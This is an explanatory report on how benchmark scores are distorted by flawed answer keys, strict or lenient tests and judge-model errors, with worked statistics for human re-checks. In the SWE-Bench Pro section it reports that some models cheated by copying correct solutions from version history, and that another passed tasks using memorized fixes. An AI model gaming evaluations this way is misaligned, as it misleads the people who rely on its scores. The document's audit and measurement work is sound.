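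After the repairs, every model did better on the repaired questions than on the benchmark as a whole. The original filter may explain this, because it let in sound questions that models couldn't answer but also some flawed ones that they could. The repair process may also have contributed. Zhai and colleagues used models to suggest some of the corrections, which could have biased the new key towards answers that models tend to give, even though human experts made the final decisions.

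### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench measures whether models can fix problems in real software. Each task starts from a problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the answer key is a set of tests based on the developers' fix. The model is given the report and the code but not the tests. Some tests in the original 2023 version rejected good fixes, so OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and released the 500 best in 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

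Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, published in February. The company ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that the model did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team verified any problem they reported.

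The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a good solution didn't need. For one task in the pylint project, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the problem description never mentions that name, so a model that fixes the problem with a function of any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that wasn't part of the task. One task in the sympy project describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

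These percentages refer to the 138 audited tasks. The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. The 16% is a minimum, since the engineers did not review the other 362 tasks. But the 59.4% is unlikely to hold for the whole benchmark. If 297 tasks were so flawed that even a perfect programmer would probably fail them, hardly any system could score much above 41%, and the best scored 80.9%.

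If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible, the highest attainable score would be 83.6%, and a system scoring 80.9% would have solved nearly all the solvable tasks. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, in at least one case with the help of memorized details of the original fix. The top scores were therefore probably lowered by tests that rejected correct solutions and raised by passes that relied partly on memorization. OpenAI did not publish corrected scores. It stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

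### SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro also takes its tasks from the history of real software projects, but they are longer and more realistic. The top score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.

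OpenAI reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, a researcher classed 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark) after AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code. In the other, five software engineers assessed each task, forming their own view before looking at the filter's analysis, and classed 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, and it has withdrawn its recommendation.

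Some of the faults were tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task in which the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed.

Other faults raised scores. The engineers judged 482 of the 731 tasks sound, so a system that passed only sound tasks could score at most 66%. The best system passed about 587 tasks, which means that at least 105 of its passes were on tasks the engineers considered broken. Some of those tasks had tests that accepted incomplete fixes. In others, a model may have guessed a requirement that the instructions left out. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped the benchmark in mid-June 2026 because some models had cheated by copying the correct solution from a project's version history.

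Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with a test called DeepSWE, and its ranking of coding agents changed. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73. It is unclear how much of this was due to SWE-Bench Pro's faults, because DeepSWE has different tasks.

### What audits of failed items miss

When auditors review only a preselected part of a benchmark, the error rate in that part is far higher than the minimum error rate it implies for the whole benchmark.

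| Benchmark | Items reviewed | Flawed, as a share of those reviewed | Flawed, as a minimum share of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5,440 of 50,000 | 54% | 6% |
| TACRED test set | 2,350 of 15,509 | 42% | 6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | 59% | 16% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, agent-assisted review | 286 of 731 | 70% | 27% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, engineers' review | 286 of 731 | 87% | 34% |

The true rate for the whole can be well above the minimum, as the experts found when they checked ImageNet's unflagged images.

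Auditors who review only failed items can find good answers that the metric marked wrong, but they can't find bad answers that it marked right. Suppose a system passes 800 of 1,000 items, but 60 of the passes are really wrong and 60 of the failures are really right. The errors cancel, so the score of 80% is correct. An auditor who reviews only the failures will find the 60 good answers and raise the score to 86%.

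Audits that checked more than the models' failures suggest that wrongly accepted answers are common enough to matter. Alt and colleagues changed 8.9% of the labels in TACRED's control group, even though at least 39 of the 49 models had agreed with the key on each example. Correcting such labels takes points away from most models. The 8.9% rate can't be applied to the whole test set, because almost all of the control group's examples were labelled with some relation, while about four fifths of TACRED's examples are labelled "no relation". The annotators changed none of the 20 "no relation" labels in the control group.

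The two coding audits also differ in how they selected tasks for review. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI chose tasks that o3 had trouble passing, and its list of faults has no category for tests that are too lenient. The filter for SWE-Bench Pro also examined the tests. Lenient tests were the fault engineers picked most often for 9.4% of that benchmark's tasks, or about 69, while the agent-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. Auditors can reduce the bias toward failed items by adding a random sample of passed items to their review.

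Selecting items for review by one model's failures can also distort a ranking. Suppose overly strict tests wrongly fail two equally good models, A and B, on 30 tasks each, with 10 of those tasks in common. If an auditor reviews only the tasks that A failed, the corrections will add 30 tasks to A's score but only 10 to B's, and A will rank 20 tasks ahead. Selecting items by the failures of many different models, as Alt and colleagues did, makes this less likely.

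At best, an audit brings a score closer to the judgment competent people would make of the same outputs. It does not correct any mismatch between test inputs and live inputs, and a project's maintainers may still reject code that passes a sound set of tests. An audit can therefore show that a score is wrong, but researchers have to compare the original and corrected scores with results from outside the benchmark to learn whether the corrected score predicts real use better.

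## How a human re-check of system outputs is designed and analysed

A human re-check of a few hundred scored outputs is enough to estimate how often the system is right, how often the metric marks wrong outputs as right, and how often it marks right outputs as wrong.

Suppose an insurer's chatbot has answered 1,000 stored customer questions, and a judge model, used as the metric, has passed 700 of the replies. The insurer can pay people to check 200 replies.

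### Drawing the sample

The insurer should draw 100 replies from the 700 passes and 100 from the 300 fails. Each draw has to be random, not limited to replies that look suspicious. A plain random sample of 200 would also work here, since it would contain about 60 fails. But if the metric failed only 5% of replies, such a sample would contain about ten, too few to show how often the metric rejects good work.

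The right sample size for a re-check depends on the decision it will inform. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a 2022 survey of evaluation practices for generated text, recommends that researchers estimate beforehand how large a difference they need to detect. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many judgements, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

### What the judges see

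The judges should not know which replies the metric passed, because a judge who knows a reply failed may look harder for faults. They also should not know who or what wrote each reply. In *A Confederacy of Models* (2023), a study of creative writing, experienced assessors rated human and AI stories under random identifiers. They knew the set contained both, but not which stories were which. Style can still reveal the author, so blinding is rarely perfect.

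The insurer should shuffle some human replies known to be good in with the chatbot's, in the same format, to measure how often the judges reject good work. For example, it could use 50 replies that experienced staff wrote and supervisors approved.

The insurer needs to write down what counts as an acceptable reply before judging starts. The standard should be specific, such as "A supervisor would send this reply unchanged", because each judge would have to invent a standard for "good quality". The instructions should also explain how to judge borderline cases, such as a correct reply that omits a deadline. A pilot helps to find these cases. For *Beyond Naturalness* (2026), a study of automatic evaluators of synthetic speech, three professional linguists first rated 50 samples, reviewed their disagreements together and refined the guidelines. It is safer to leave pilot items out of the final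 count because the judges have already discussed them.

Many published evaluations omit these details. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, checked what 284 recent papers on long-form text generation reported about their human evaluations. Only about half included guidelines for the judges or explained why they chose the qualities being rated, and very few reported a power analysis or statistical confidence.

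### Measuring agreement

Several people should judge each reply independently, then settle disagreements by majority vote or discussion. The researcher should calculate agreement from the votes cast before any discussion.

The share of replies on which two judges agree can be misleading, because they will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

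Suppose two judges agree on 90 of 100 replies. If each accepts half the replies, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa is 0.8. If each accepts 90%, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and kappa is 0.44. *Frankentext* (2025), a study of AI-written stories, uses this effect to explain how raw agreement can be high when coefficients are low. Mei and colleagues' readers agreed on 81% of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51.

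Kappa therefore depends on the mix of items as well as on the judges. Half the items in the insurer's sample are fails, so its kappa may differ from what the same judges would get on a simple random sample. It is best to report raw agreement, kappa and the share of replies each judge accepted.

Similarly, Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and it works with more than two raters and with missing ratings. *Beyond Naturalness* calls three raters the practical minimum for a stable estimate. For ratings on a scale, a weighted kappa penalises small disagreements less than large ones. *A Confederacy of Models* reports a weighted kappa of 0.48, with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.54.

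Low agreement between judges can mean that the standard is vague or that the outputs hardly differ. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, reports that agreement on generated text is usually below the acceptable level on most scales. It also cites an argument against maximizing agreement, because language is varied and people can reasonably differ about it. High agreement doesn't prove the judges right, since they may all misread the same clause of the insurance policy.

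### Calculating the result

Suppose the judges accept 90 of the 100 passes and 30 of the 100 fails. Scaling these rates up to all 1,000 replies gives:

| | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric passed | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Metric failed | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

The two-sided estimator weights the judges' acceptance rate in each group by that group's share of all outputs, which gives an estimated true rate of 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 30% = 72%. The metric's 70% was nearly right only because its errors almost cancelled. It rejected 90 of the 720 acceptable replies, a false rejection rate of 12.5%, and accepted 70 of the 280 unacceptable ones, a false acceptance rate of 25%.

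It is easy to forget the weights, and the error rates are then wrong. Of the 200 replies that people checked, the judges accepted 120, and the metric had failed 30 of these, an unweighted false rejection rate of 25%. The judges rejected the other 80, and the metric had passed ten of these, an unweighted false acceptance rate of 12.5%. The correct rates are the reverse, 12.5% for false rejection and 25% for false acceptance, because the metric failed a much larger share of the sample than of the full set. If the insurer put the unweighted rates into the correction formula given earlier, it would wrongly estimate the true rate at 92%.

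The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.7² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100 + 0.3² × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100) = 4.9 points

The true rate is therefore probably between 67% and 77%. By a similar calculation, the false rejection rate is 12.5%, give or take about 3 points, and the false acceptance rate is 25%, give or take about 11. The second margin is wider because that estimate depends heavily on the ten passes that the judges rejected. None of these margins allows for mistakes by the judges or for live questions that differ from the stored ones.

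### Checking only one side

Re-checking only the outputs marked as fails would have raised the insurer's score from 70% to 79%, and re-checking only the passes would have lowered it to 63%. A one-sided check can move the score in only one direction, so the direction of the change does not show whether the metric is too strict or too lenient overall.

One-sided results are still useful as bounds. If the judges are reliable, 79% is an estimate of the highest the true rate could be, and 63% of the lowest. If both kinds of re-check are done on the same outputs and by the same standard, they can be combined to estimate the true rate as 70 + 9 − 7 = 72%.

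A one-sided re-check may be enough when the kind of error it misses is rare, as false acceptances usually are with exact match. But confirming that the error is rare takes a fair number of judgements. If judges accept all of 60 randomly chosen passes, the share of bad outputs among the passes could still be nearly 5%. In the insurer's case, that would be up to 34 replies, or 3.4 points on the score.

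### Judge noise and the human baseline

Human judges' mistakes can look like errors by the metric. Suppose each final verdict in the insurer's re-check has a 10% chance of being wrong in either direction. If all of the passes and 25% of the fails were in fact acceptable, the judges would accept 90% of the passes and 30% of the fails. The true share of acceptable outputs would be 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 25% = 77.5%, and every apparent false acceptance by the metric would be a judge's mistake.

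Using several judges reduces this noise. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Adding judges helps much less if all three tend to misjudge the same replies.

The known good human work shows how often judges reject good work. Suppose the judges accept 40 of the 50 staff replies, a human baseline of 80%. The insurer could divide the chatbot's 72% acceptance rate by this baseline to get an adjusted rate of 72% ÷ 80% = 90%. Researchers have reported software maintainers' reviews of AI-written code in this way.

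Dividing by the baseline assumes that the judges reject good chatbot replies as often as good staff replies, and that they never accept a bad reply. The second assumption tends to inflate the scores of weak systems. Suppose the judges accept 80% of good replies and 20% of bad ones. If they accept 40% of a weak chatbot's replies, dividing by the baseline gives 50%, but the true rate is (40 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20), or 33%. For the insurer's chatbot, the same correction gives 87% instead of 90%. The insurer could test the second assumption by also mixing in replies with deliberate errors.

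The first assumption fails if the judges recognise the staff's style and trust it more. Division gives too high a figure if some of the "known good" replies were bad and the judges rightly rejected them.

A small baseline sample adds a lot of uncertainty. With 50 staff replies, the adjusted 90% has a margin of error of about 14 points, and with 200 it would still be about 9, so the unadjusted figure is worth reporting as well. Dividing several systems' results by the same baseline doesn't change their order.

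### Combining human and automatic scores

The metric is cheap, so the insurer could run it on 20,000 replies and have people judge a random 200 of them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for combining a small, trusted sample with a large set of automatic predictions. For an average, the formula is:

estimate = metric's score on the large set − (metric's score on the human sample − judges' score on the human sample)

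The part in brackets measures the metric's bias. If the metric passes 70% of both the large set and the human sample, and the judges accept 72% of the human sample, the bias is −2 points and the estimate is 72%. The estimate is right on average, however bad the metric is, as long as the human sample is drawn at random from the same population. Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the "difference estimator".

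The 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(variance of the metric's errors ÷ n + variance of the metric's scores ÷ N)

Here n is the number of outputs that people judged and N is the number that only the metric scored. When N is very large, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample, so running the metric on another 20,000 replies would barely reduce it.

A later version, called PPI++, adjusts how much weight the metric gets. Suppose the random sample contains 150 passes and 50 fails, and the judges again accept 90% of the passes and 30% of the fails. The judges and the metric both score the sample at 75%, so the original formula leaves the metric's overall score of 70% uncorrected. But the sample's pass rate is five points too high, and the judges accept passes only 60 points more often than fails. PPI++ therefore lowers the judges' 75% by about 0.6 times the five-point excess, which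 gives 72%.

The two-sided estimator gives the same answer. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the two methods are equivalent in large samples for yes-or-no judgements, and that no other method of the standard kind gets a smaller margin of error from the same data.

### Correcting a judge model's score

The other main approach is to reverse the effect of f and g with the formula given earlier, as Lee and colleagues recommend for judge models. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. With 200 human judgements, 20,000 automatic ones and the error rates in the insurer's example, the methods compare as follows:

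| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human judgements alone | ±6.2 points |
| Original prediction-powered formula | ±5.6 points |
| PPI++ or two-sided estimator | ±4.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±8.1 points |

Here the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than ignoring the metric, because it divides by 1 − f − g, which magnifies any error in the estimates when the metric is poor.

Chen and colleagues found the same order with real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. They treated users' votes as the truth and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judge models for three pairs of models. When they used human votes on only 10% of the comparisons, about 40 to 50 per pair of models, the 90% intervals from PPI++ averaged 27 to 30 points wide. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them nearly useless. Intervals based on the judge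 model's raw verdicts were narrow, but for some pairs they never contained the true value.

Lee and colleagues also calculated when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats spending the same budget on human judgements alone. If a judge model is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, it must be right at least 85% of the time when the system's true score is near 50%, and more often otherwise. None of the seven judge models they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is easier to judge.

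Rogan–Gladen has the advantage that it can stay accurate when the system's quality changes. Suppose the insurer improves its chatbot and the metric now passes 80% of replies, while f and g are still 12.5% and 25%. The correction rightly gives a true rate of 88%. Applying the old acceptance rates of 90% and 30% would give 78%, because they were measured on the worse chatbot, when more of both the passes and the fails were bad replies. A new human sample would fix this, but it costs money.

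Reusing the old f and g is safe only if the metric treats the new system's outputs the same way. Otherwise, the correction can increase the error, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Fiedler compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher. The raw verdicts of one judge model, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval that firmly excluded zero.

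Mistral Large was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The quantity 1 − f − g, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell good answers from bad ones, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. PPI++ with separate human-checked samples for each model estimated that Gemma was 14.9 points ahead. Gemma was in fact ahead, but the interval, from 5.9 to 23.7 points, still did not contain the true gap.

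Fiedler recommends reporting f, g and 1 − f − g with intervals and, when comparing models, the difference in 1 − f − g between them. A report should also state which correction it used and whether the models shared a calibration sample. If these checks give poor results, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction with the most favourable result. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* offers an extension that allows error rates to differ between parts of the test set.

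Adding more judge models isn't a reliable fix. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that a panel's size matters less than how much its members' errors overlap. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time reach 90% by majority vote if their errors are independent, but only 82%, by the paper's formula, if the correlation between their errors is 0.5.

### How much human work a metric can save

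If the metric has scored a very large set of outputs, the share of human judgements it saves is about the square of the correlation between its scores and the human judgements. In the insurer's example, the correlation is about 0.61 and its square is 0.375, so 200 human judgements combined with the metric are as informative as 320 without it.

A similar rule applies to comparing two systems. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, run both systems on the same inputs and take the difference between their scores on each one. The saving in human annotation is then about the square of the correlation between the human differences and the metric's differences. A metric can therefore estimate one system's quality well but save little work in a comparison if it can't detect small differences between the two systems' outputs. Tests on six machine translation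 datasets supported the method, and comparing systems on the same inputs was generally more efficient than using separate inputs.

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how much human checking a judge model can save when scores are yes-or-no. If the judge model is right no more often than the system it judges, no unbiased correction using simple random samples can improve the estimate more than doubling the human sample would. This limit holds however many outputs the judge model scores.

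Suppose, for example, that a system is right on 900 of 1,000 items and the judge model misjudges 100 of the outputs. Even if it catches every bad output, so that all its mistakes are false rejections, it will reject 200 outputs, half of them good, and people will still have to find out which half. In this case, using the judge model makes each human judgement worth at most 1.8 human judgements made without it.

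High agreement between an automated judge and experts doesn't guarantee that the judge saves human work. If a system is right 90% of the time, a judge that passed a random 90% of its outputs without reading them would agree with experts 82% of the time. Its average score would also be correct, but it would save no human work because its verdicts would contain no information about which outputs are good.

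In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, the gain from yes-or-no verdicts stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the proof doesn't depend on the models used.

The maximum gain is larger when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge model makes half as many mistakes as the system, the maximum gain doubles to a factor of four. An insurer might achieve this by giving the judge model the relevant policy clause and a checklist that the chatbot doesn't have, though it would still need human judgements to check whether that worked.

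## Human re-checks of answers, extractions, search results and translations

People re-checking text outputs have found some scores that were too low and others that were too high. In question answering, they mostly accepted answers that string matching had marked wrong. In translation, expert judges mostly rated machine output lower than less careful judges had.

### Short answers to factual questions

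Natural Questions is a benchmark of questions that people typed into Google, with up to five short reference answers each. The organisers of EfficientQA, a 2020 competition, collected new questions the same way and scored systems by exact match, ignoring trivial differences in format. Three people then rated each prediction from eight systems as definitely correct, possibly correct or definitely incorrect, whether or not it had matched a reference answer.

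Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*, report that every system's score rose when people re-checked its answers. The gains ranged from 5.7 to 13.5 points, counting only the answers that at least two raters called definitely correct. Microsoft's UnitedQA went from 54.0% to 65.8%. Many of the answers first marked wrong differed from the answer key only in wording. One system lost a point for answering that Israel split into Israel and Judah "around 930 BCE" because the key had "about 930 BCE".

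The human re-check reversed the order of two pairs of systems and left the rest of the ranking unchanged. Facebook's Hybrid system trailed UnitedQA by 0.1 points on exact match but led by 1.6 after the re-check. A small system from NAVER went from 1.4 points behind its closest rival to 2.8 ahead. Exact match also tended to reject more correct answers from better systems. At least 29% of Hybrid's rejected answers were definitely correct, compared with at least 8% for the weakest system.

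Most of these systems had learned from the benchmark's training questions to give short answers like those in the answer key. General-purpose language models often write whole sentences, so exact match penalizes them far more. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, re-checked the answers of 12 systems to 301 randomly chosen questions from Natural Questions. Two of the systems were versions of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. One received only the question, and the other also received 64 example questions with answers.

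Two of the researchers judged all 1,490 distinct answers. They could search the web and did not know which system had given an answer or whether it was in the answer key. A third judge settled the 202 disagreements.

| System | Exact match | Human judges | InstructGPT as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, question only | 12.6% | 71.4% | 77.1% |
| InstructGPT, with examples | 33.9% | 75.8% | 67.8% |
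| EMDR², the leader on exact match | 53.2% | 73.1% | 68.4% |
| DPR, an older system | 45.9% | 58.8% | 55.1% |

After the human re-check, InstructGPT with examples in its prompt rose from 11th place to first. Exact match had rejected some correct answers, such as "Jicheng" for the former name of Beijing. The key had "Peking", but Jicheng was an ancient walled city on the same site. About a tenth of the wrongly rejected answers contained the full reference answer inside a longer statement. For example, "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" was rejected because the key had only "1995".

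Kamalloo and colleagues added the accepted answers to the key and rescored the systems, so no score could fall. But this one-sided method probably did little harm with exact match.

How much exact match distorts a comparison depends on the answer key. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compares string matching with human judgement for five systems on two benchmarks. On Natural Questions, human judgement raised scores by 5 to 20 points and changed every system's rank; ChatGPT-4 and BingChat swapped first and second place. On TriviaQA, no score rose by more than five points and the ranking stayed the same. TriviaQA's answer key lists alternative names for many answers, which probably explains much of the difference.

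Strict matching can also lower human baselines. SQuAD 1.1 is a reading test whose answers are phrases from a given paragraph. Its makers estimated human performance by comparing one worker's phrase with other workers' phrases, so a worker who included an extra word could lose the point. Declerck and colleagues argue that this probably underestimates how well people perform. The best systems beat the human baseline by 8.3 points on exact match, but some of that lead may come from learning where annotators usually start and end a phrase.

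### Judge models in place of string matching

Developers now often grade answers by giving a judge model the question, the reference answer and the system's answer. For SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 to label each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Judge models accept most of the good answers that exact match wrongly rejects. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, InstructGPT as a judge accepted 344 of 493 such answers. Its ranking of the 12 systems was also much closer to the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.23 for exact match (1 means the rankings are identical, and about 0 means they are unrelated).

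But the judge model ranked the wrong system first. The human judges rejected 86 answers that InstructGPT gave when it was shown no examples, including 47 long answers with claims they could not trace to a source. The judge model accepted 30 of those 47, so its false acceptance rate for this system was at least 35%. Its false rejection rate was about 6%. By the formula given earlier, a judge with these error rates overstates the accuracy of any system that is right less than about 85% of the time. For the version that was shown examples of short answers, the judge model's accuracy estimate was eight points too low. GPT-4 was a better judge, accepting only 9 of the 47 unsupported answers.

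The human verdicts are sometimes debatable too. When asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, InstructGPT named Jack Nicholson. Kamalloo and colleagues count this as wrong because Nicholson received the award in 1976, but it was for a film released in 1975.

Human raters can also be too lenient if the standard allows it. When Min and colleagues also counted "possibly correct" answers, UnitedQA's score rose from 65.8% to 78.1%. Some of the extra answers deserved credit, since the right answer to a question about the latest season of a television show depends on the year. But the raters also accepted "some 185 billion years ago" as a possible date for when certain rocks formed, which is more than ten times the age of the universe. Min and colleagues therefore use the stricter count as their main result.

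Judge models make other mistakes when they grade expert work. *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compares them with human graders on three real exams for Brazilian lawyers. On one criminal law question, GPT-4o was supposed to grade only the second part of the answer but graded both parts together. It awarded 2.0 points out of a possible 1.25, which brought the candidate's total to 10.35 out of 10. Its marks on that exam differed from the human grader's by an average of 0.23 points per item, so the average gave little sign of the problem. Checking for marks above the maximum would have caught the error.

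### Reading the chosen option

Scoring can be strict or lenient even when a multiple-choice question has one right letter, because the software has to identify which letter the model chose.

One method of scoring multiple-choice answers compares the probabilities that the model assigns to each option's letter as the first word of its response. It is quick, but *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) points out that a response such as "A possible answer could be C" begins with A. The software would record option A, although the response gives C as the answer.

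Another method searches the finished response for phrases such as "the answer is". *ABCD* (2026) reports that on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the main search pattern worked on over 95% of responses from most models, but on only about 70% to 80% of those from two DeepSeek models. The failures came mainly from formatting, such as missing spaces. If a model chose the right option 80% of the time, but the software could not read a quarter of its responses and counted them as wrong, the model would score only 60%. Many scoring programs therefore try other patterns or guess an option, which introduces other errors.

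A language model can also read the response and extract the letter. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had four annotators read 1,000 outputs from eight small models (one to eight billion parameters) and compared the annotators' readings with those of all three methods. They found that model extractors accept responses that contradict themselves. If a response argues for option B but ends with "the answer is C", an extractor may return C. An exam grader might do the same, but a user who read the whole response would not know which answer to trust.

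Current evaluations often combine methods. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) applies a series of search patterns, then asks GPT-4o-mini for the answer letter and keeps the pattern's result only as a fallback. The developers of the European model EuroLLM-22B chose a judge model after people re-checked answers from newer and larger models than those Molfese and colleagues tested. According to *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), annotators reviewed 1,200 answers from Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, drawn at random from four benchmarks. Every prompt had asked for the phrase "the answer is X", which should have made the answers easy to find by pattern. Only one person checked each answer, so the re-check could not measure how often annotators would have disagreed.

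The forum post *new paper it is time to move on from mcqs for llm* summarises a proposal by researchers to drop the options from multiple-choice questions, let models answer freely, and have a language model match each answer to the reference. The researchers tested the idea on MATH, a benchmark whose final answers can be verified, and found that multiple-choice results were a poor guide to which problems a model could solve without options. For example, a model may be able to rule out three wrong options without being able to work out the right answer.

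### Facts extracted from text

NYT10 is a popular dataset for relation extraction, which TACRED also tests. Its makers labeled sentences from New York Times articles automatically by matching them with Freebase, a database of facts. If Freebase lists someone as a company's chief executive, any sentence that names both gets that label, even if it doesn't state that relation. If Freebase lists no relation between them, the label is "no relation". Scoring against these labels can therefore penalize systems for extracting facts that are in the text and reward them for extracting facts that are not.

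For *Manual Evaluation Matters* (2021), Gao, Han and colleagues had four annotators relabel 9,744 test sentences without seeing the automatic labels. The sample contained every sentence automatically labelled with a relation, plus the 5,000 "no relation" sentences that a model scored as most likely to contain one. Only 69.1% of the facts in the automatic labels were right, and those labels included only 33.9% of the facts that the annotators found.

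These rates do not apply to the whole test set, because half of the sample was suspicious sentences. *Active Testing* (2020) reports a check of 400 random pairs of names from the same test set. In the answer key, 35 of them (8.75%) were wrongly marked as having no relation.

Every model Gao and colleagues tested had a higher F1 on the human labels. Some of that gain may come from an easier test, since the new set leaves out most of the "no relation" sentences, on which a system can only lose points. The change in the ranking is more informative. Among models not built on a pretrained language model, RESIDE had the highest F1 on the automatic labels (40.5), but on the human labels it had the lowest of all the models (43.3). RESIDE also uses the types of the named entities, and Gao and colleagues suspect that it had learned which types tend to occur together instead of using the rest of the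 sentence.

BERT, an early pretrained language model, had the best overall F1 on both the automatic and the human labels. But on the same examples, its most confident predictions scored much higher than an older model's under the automatic labels and lower under the human ones. Automatic labels based on Freebase can count a guess as correct even when the text doesn't support it. For example, models such as BERT may conclude that Arthur Schnitzler was born in Vienna from a sentence saying only that he wrote a story set there. He was born there, so the guess is marked as right. A company that extracts facts from its own documents would get false records if the system made the same guess about people born elsewhere.

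Gao and colleagues published their human labels as a replacement test set. A judge model that has already learned where Schnitzler was born could repeat the automatic key's mistake, so it should be instructed to check whether the sentence supports the fact, not whether the fact is true.

### Search results better than the key

Search benchmarks often have incomplete answer keys because nobody can read every passage in a large collection. MS MARCO, for example, contains 8.8 million passages and real queries from Bing. Assessors saw about ten passages per query and marked one that contained an answer, but they did not have to find the best one. The key lists only one passage for 94% of the 6,980 queries in the public test set. A system earns 1 point for ranking that passage first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on down to tenth place.

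Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021), in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, tested whether people would prefer the marked passages to a system's top results. Their system, 30th on the leaderboard, ranked the marked passage first for 1,868 queries. For the other 5,112, crowd workers saw the marked passage and the system's top result side by side, in random order, and preferred the system's result 58.6% of the time. For a query about the steps of a waltz, the marked passage covered only the leader's steps and referred to a diagram the reader could not see. The system's top result explained the basic box step, but it earned less than a full point because it was not the marked passage.

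The crowd workers' judgments were noisy. On queries where the system and the key agreed, workers compared the marked passage with the system's second choice and preferred the marked one only 65.7% of the time. If the marked passage was always better, the workers were wrong about a third of the time, and correcting the 58.6% for that error rate would raise it to about 77%. This estimate is rough because the second choice may sometimes have been better.

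Arabzadeh and colleagues then built a new answer key for 500 queries. Workers compared the top results of leading systems with each other and with the marked passages, and the passage they preferred for each query usually became the new right answer. Under this key, a system that always ranked the old marked passages first would score 0.33 out of 1. When Arabzadeh and colleagues rescored 16 systems, the former leader fell to seventh and the system previously in third place rose to first.

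They recommend keeping the answer key up to date. Whenever a system returns a new top result, people would compare it with the best answer known so far and keep the one they prefer. A judge model would also have to compare passages, since one that only decides whether each passage is relevant could reasonably accept both waltz passages.

### Translation and the claim of human parity

In 2018, researchers at Microsoft reported that their Chinese–English system translated news as well as professional translators. Bilingual crowd workers had rated single sentences and scored the human and machine translations similarly. Groups led by Samuel Läubli and Antonio Toral re-examined the claim and found that professional translators could tell the human and machine translations apart, although crowd workers could not.

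*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) examines the choice of judges, the lack of context and the quality of the human translations used for comparison. Some errors can't be seen in a single sentence. If a system translates a company's name in two ways, for example, each sentence may look fine, but a reader of the whole article may think there are two companies. Judges who see full documents can therefore rate machine translations lower.

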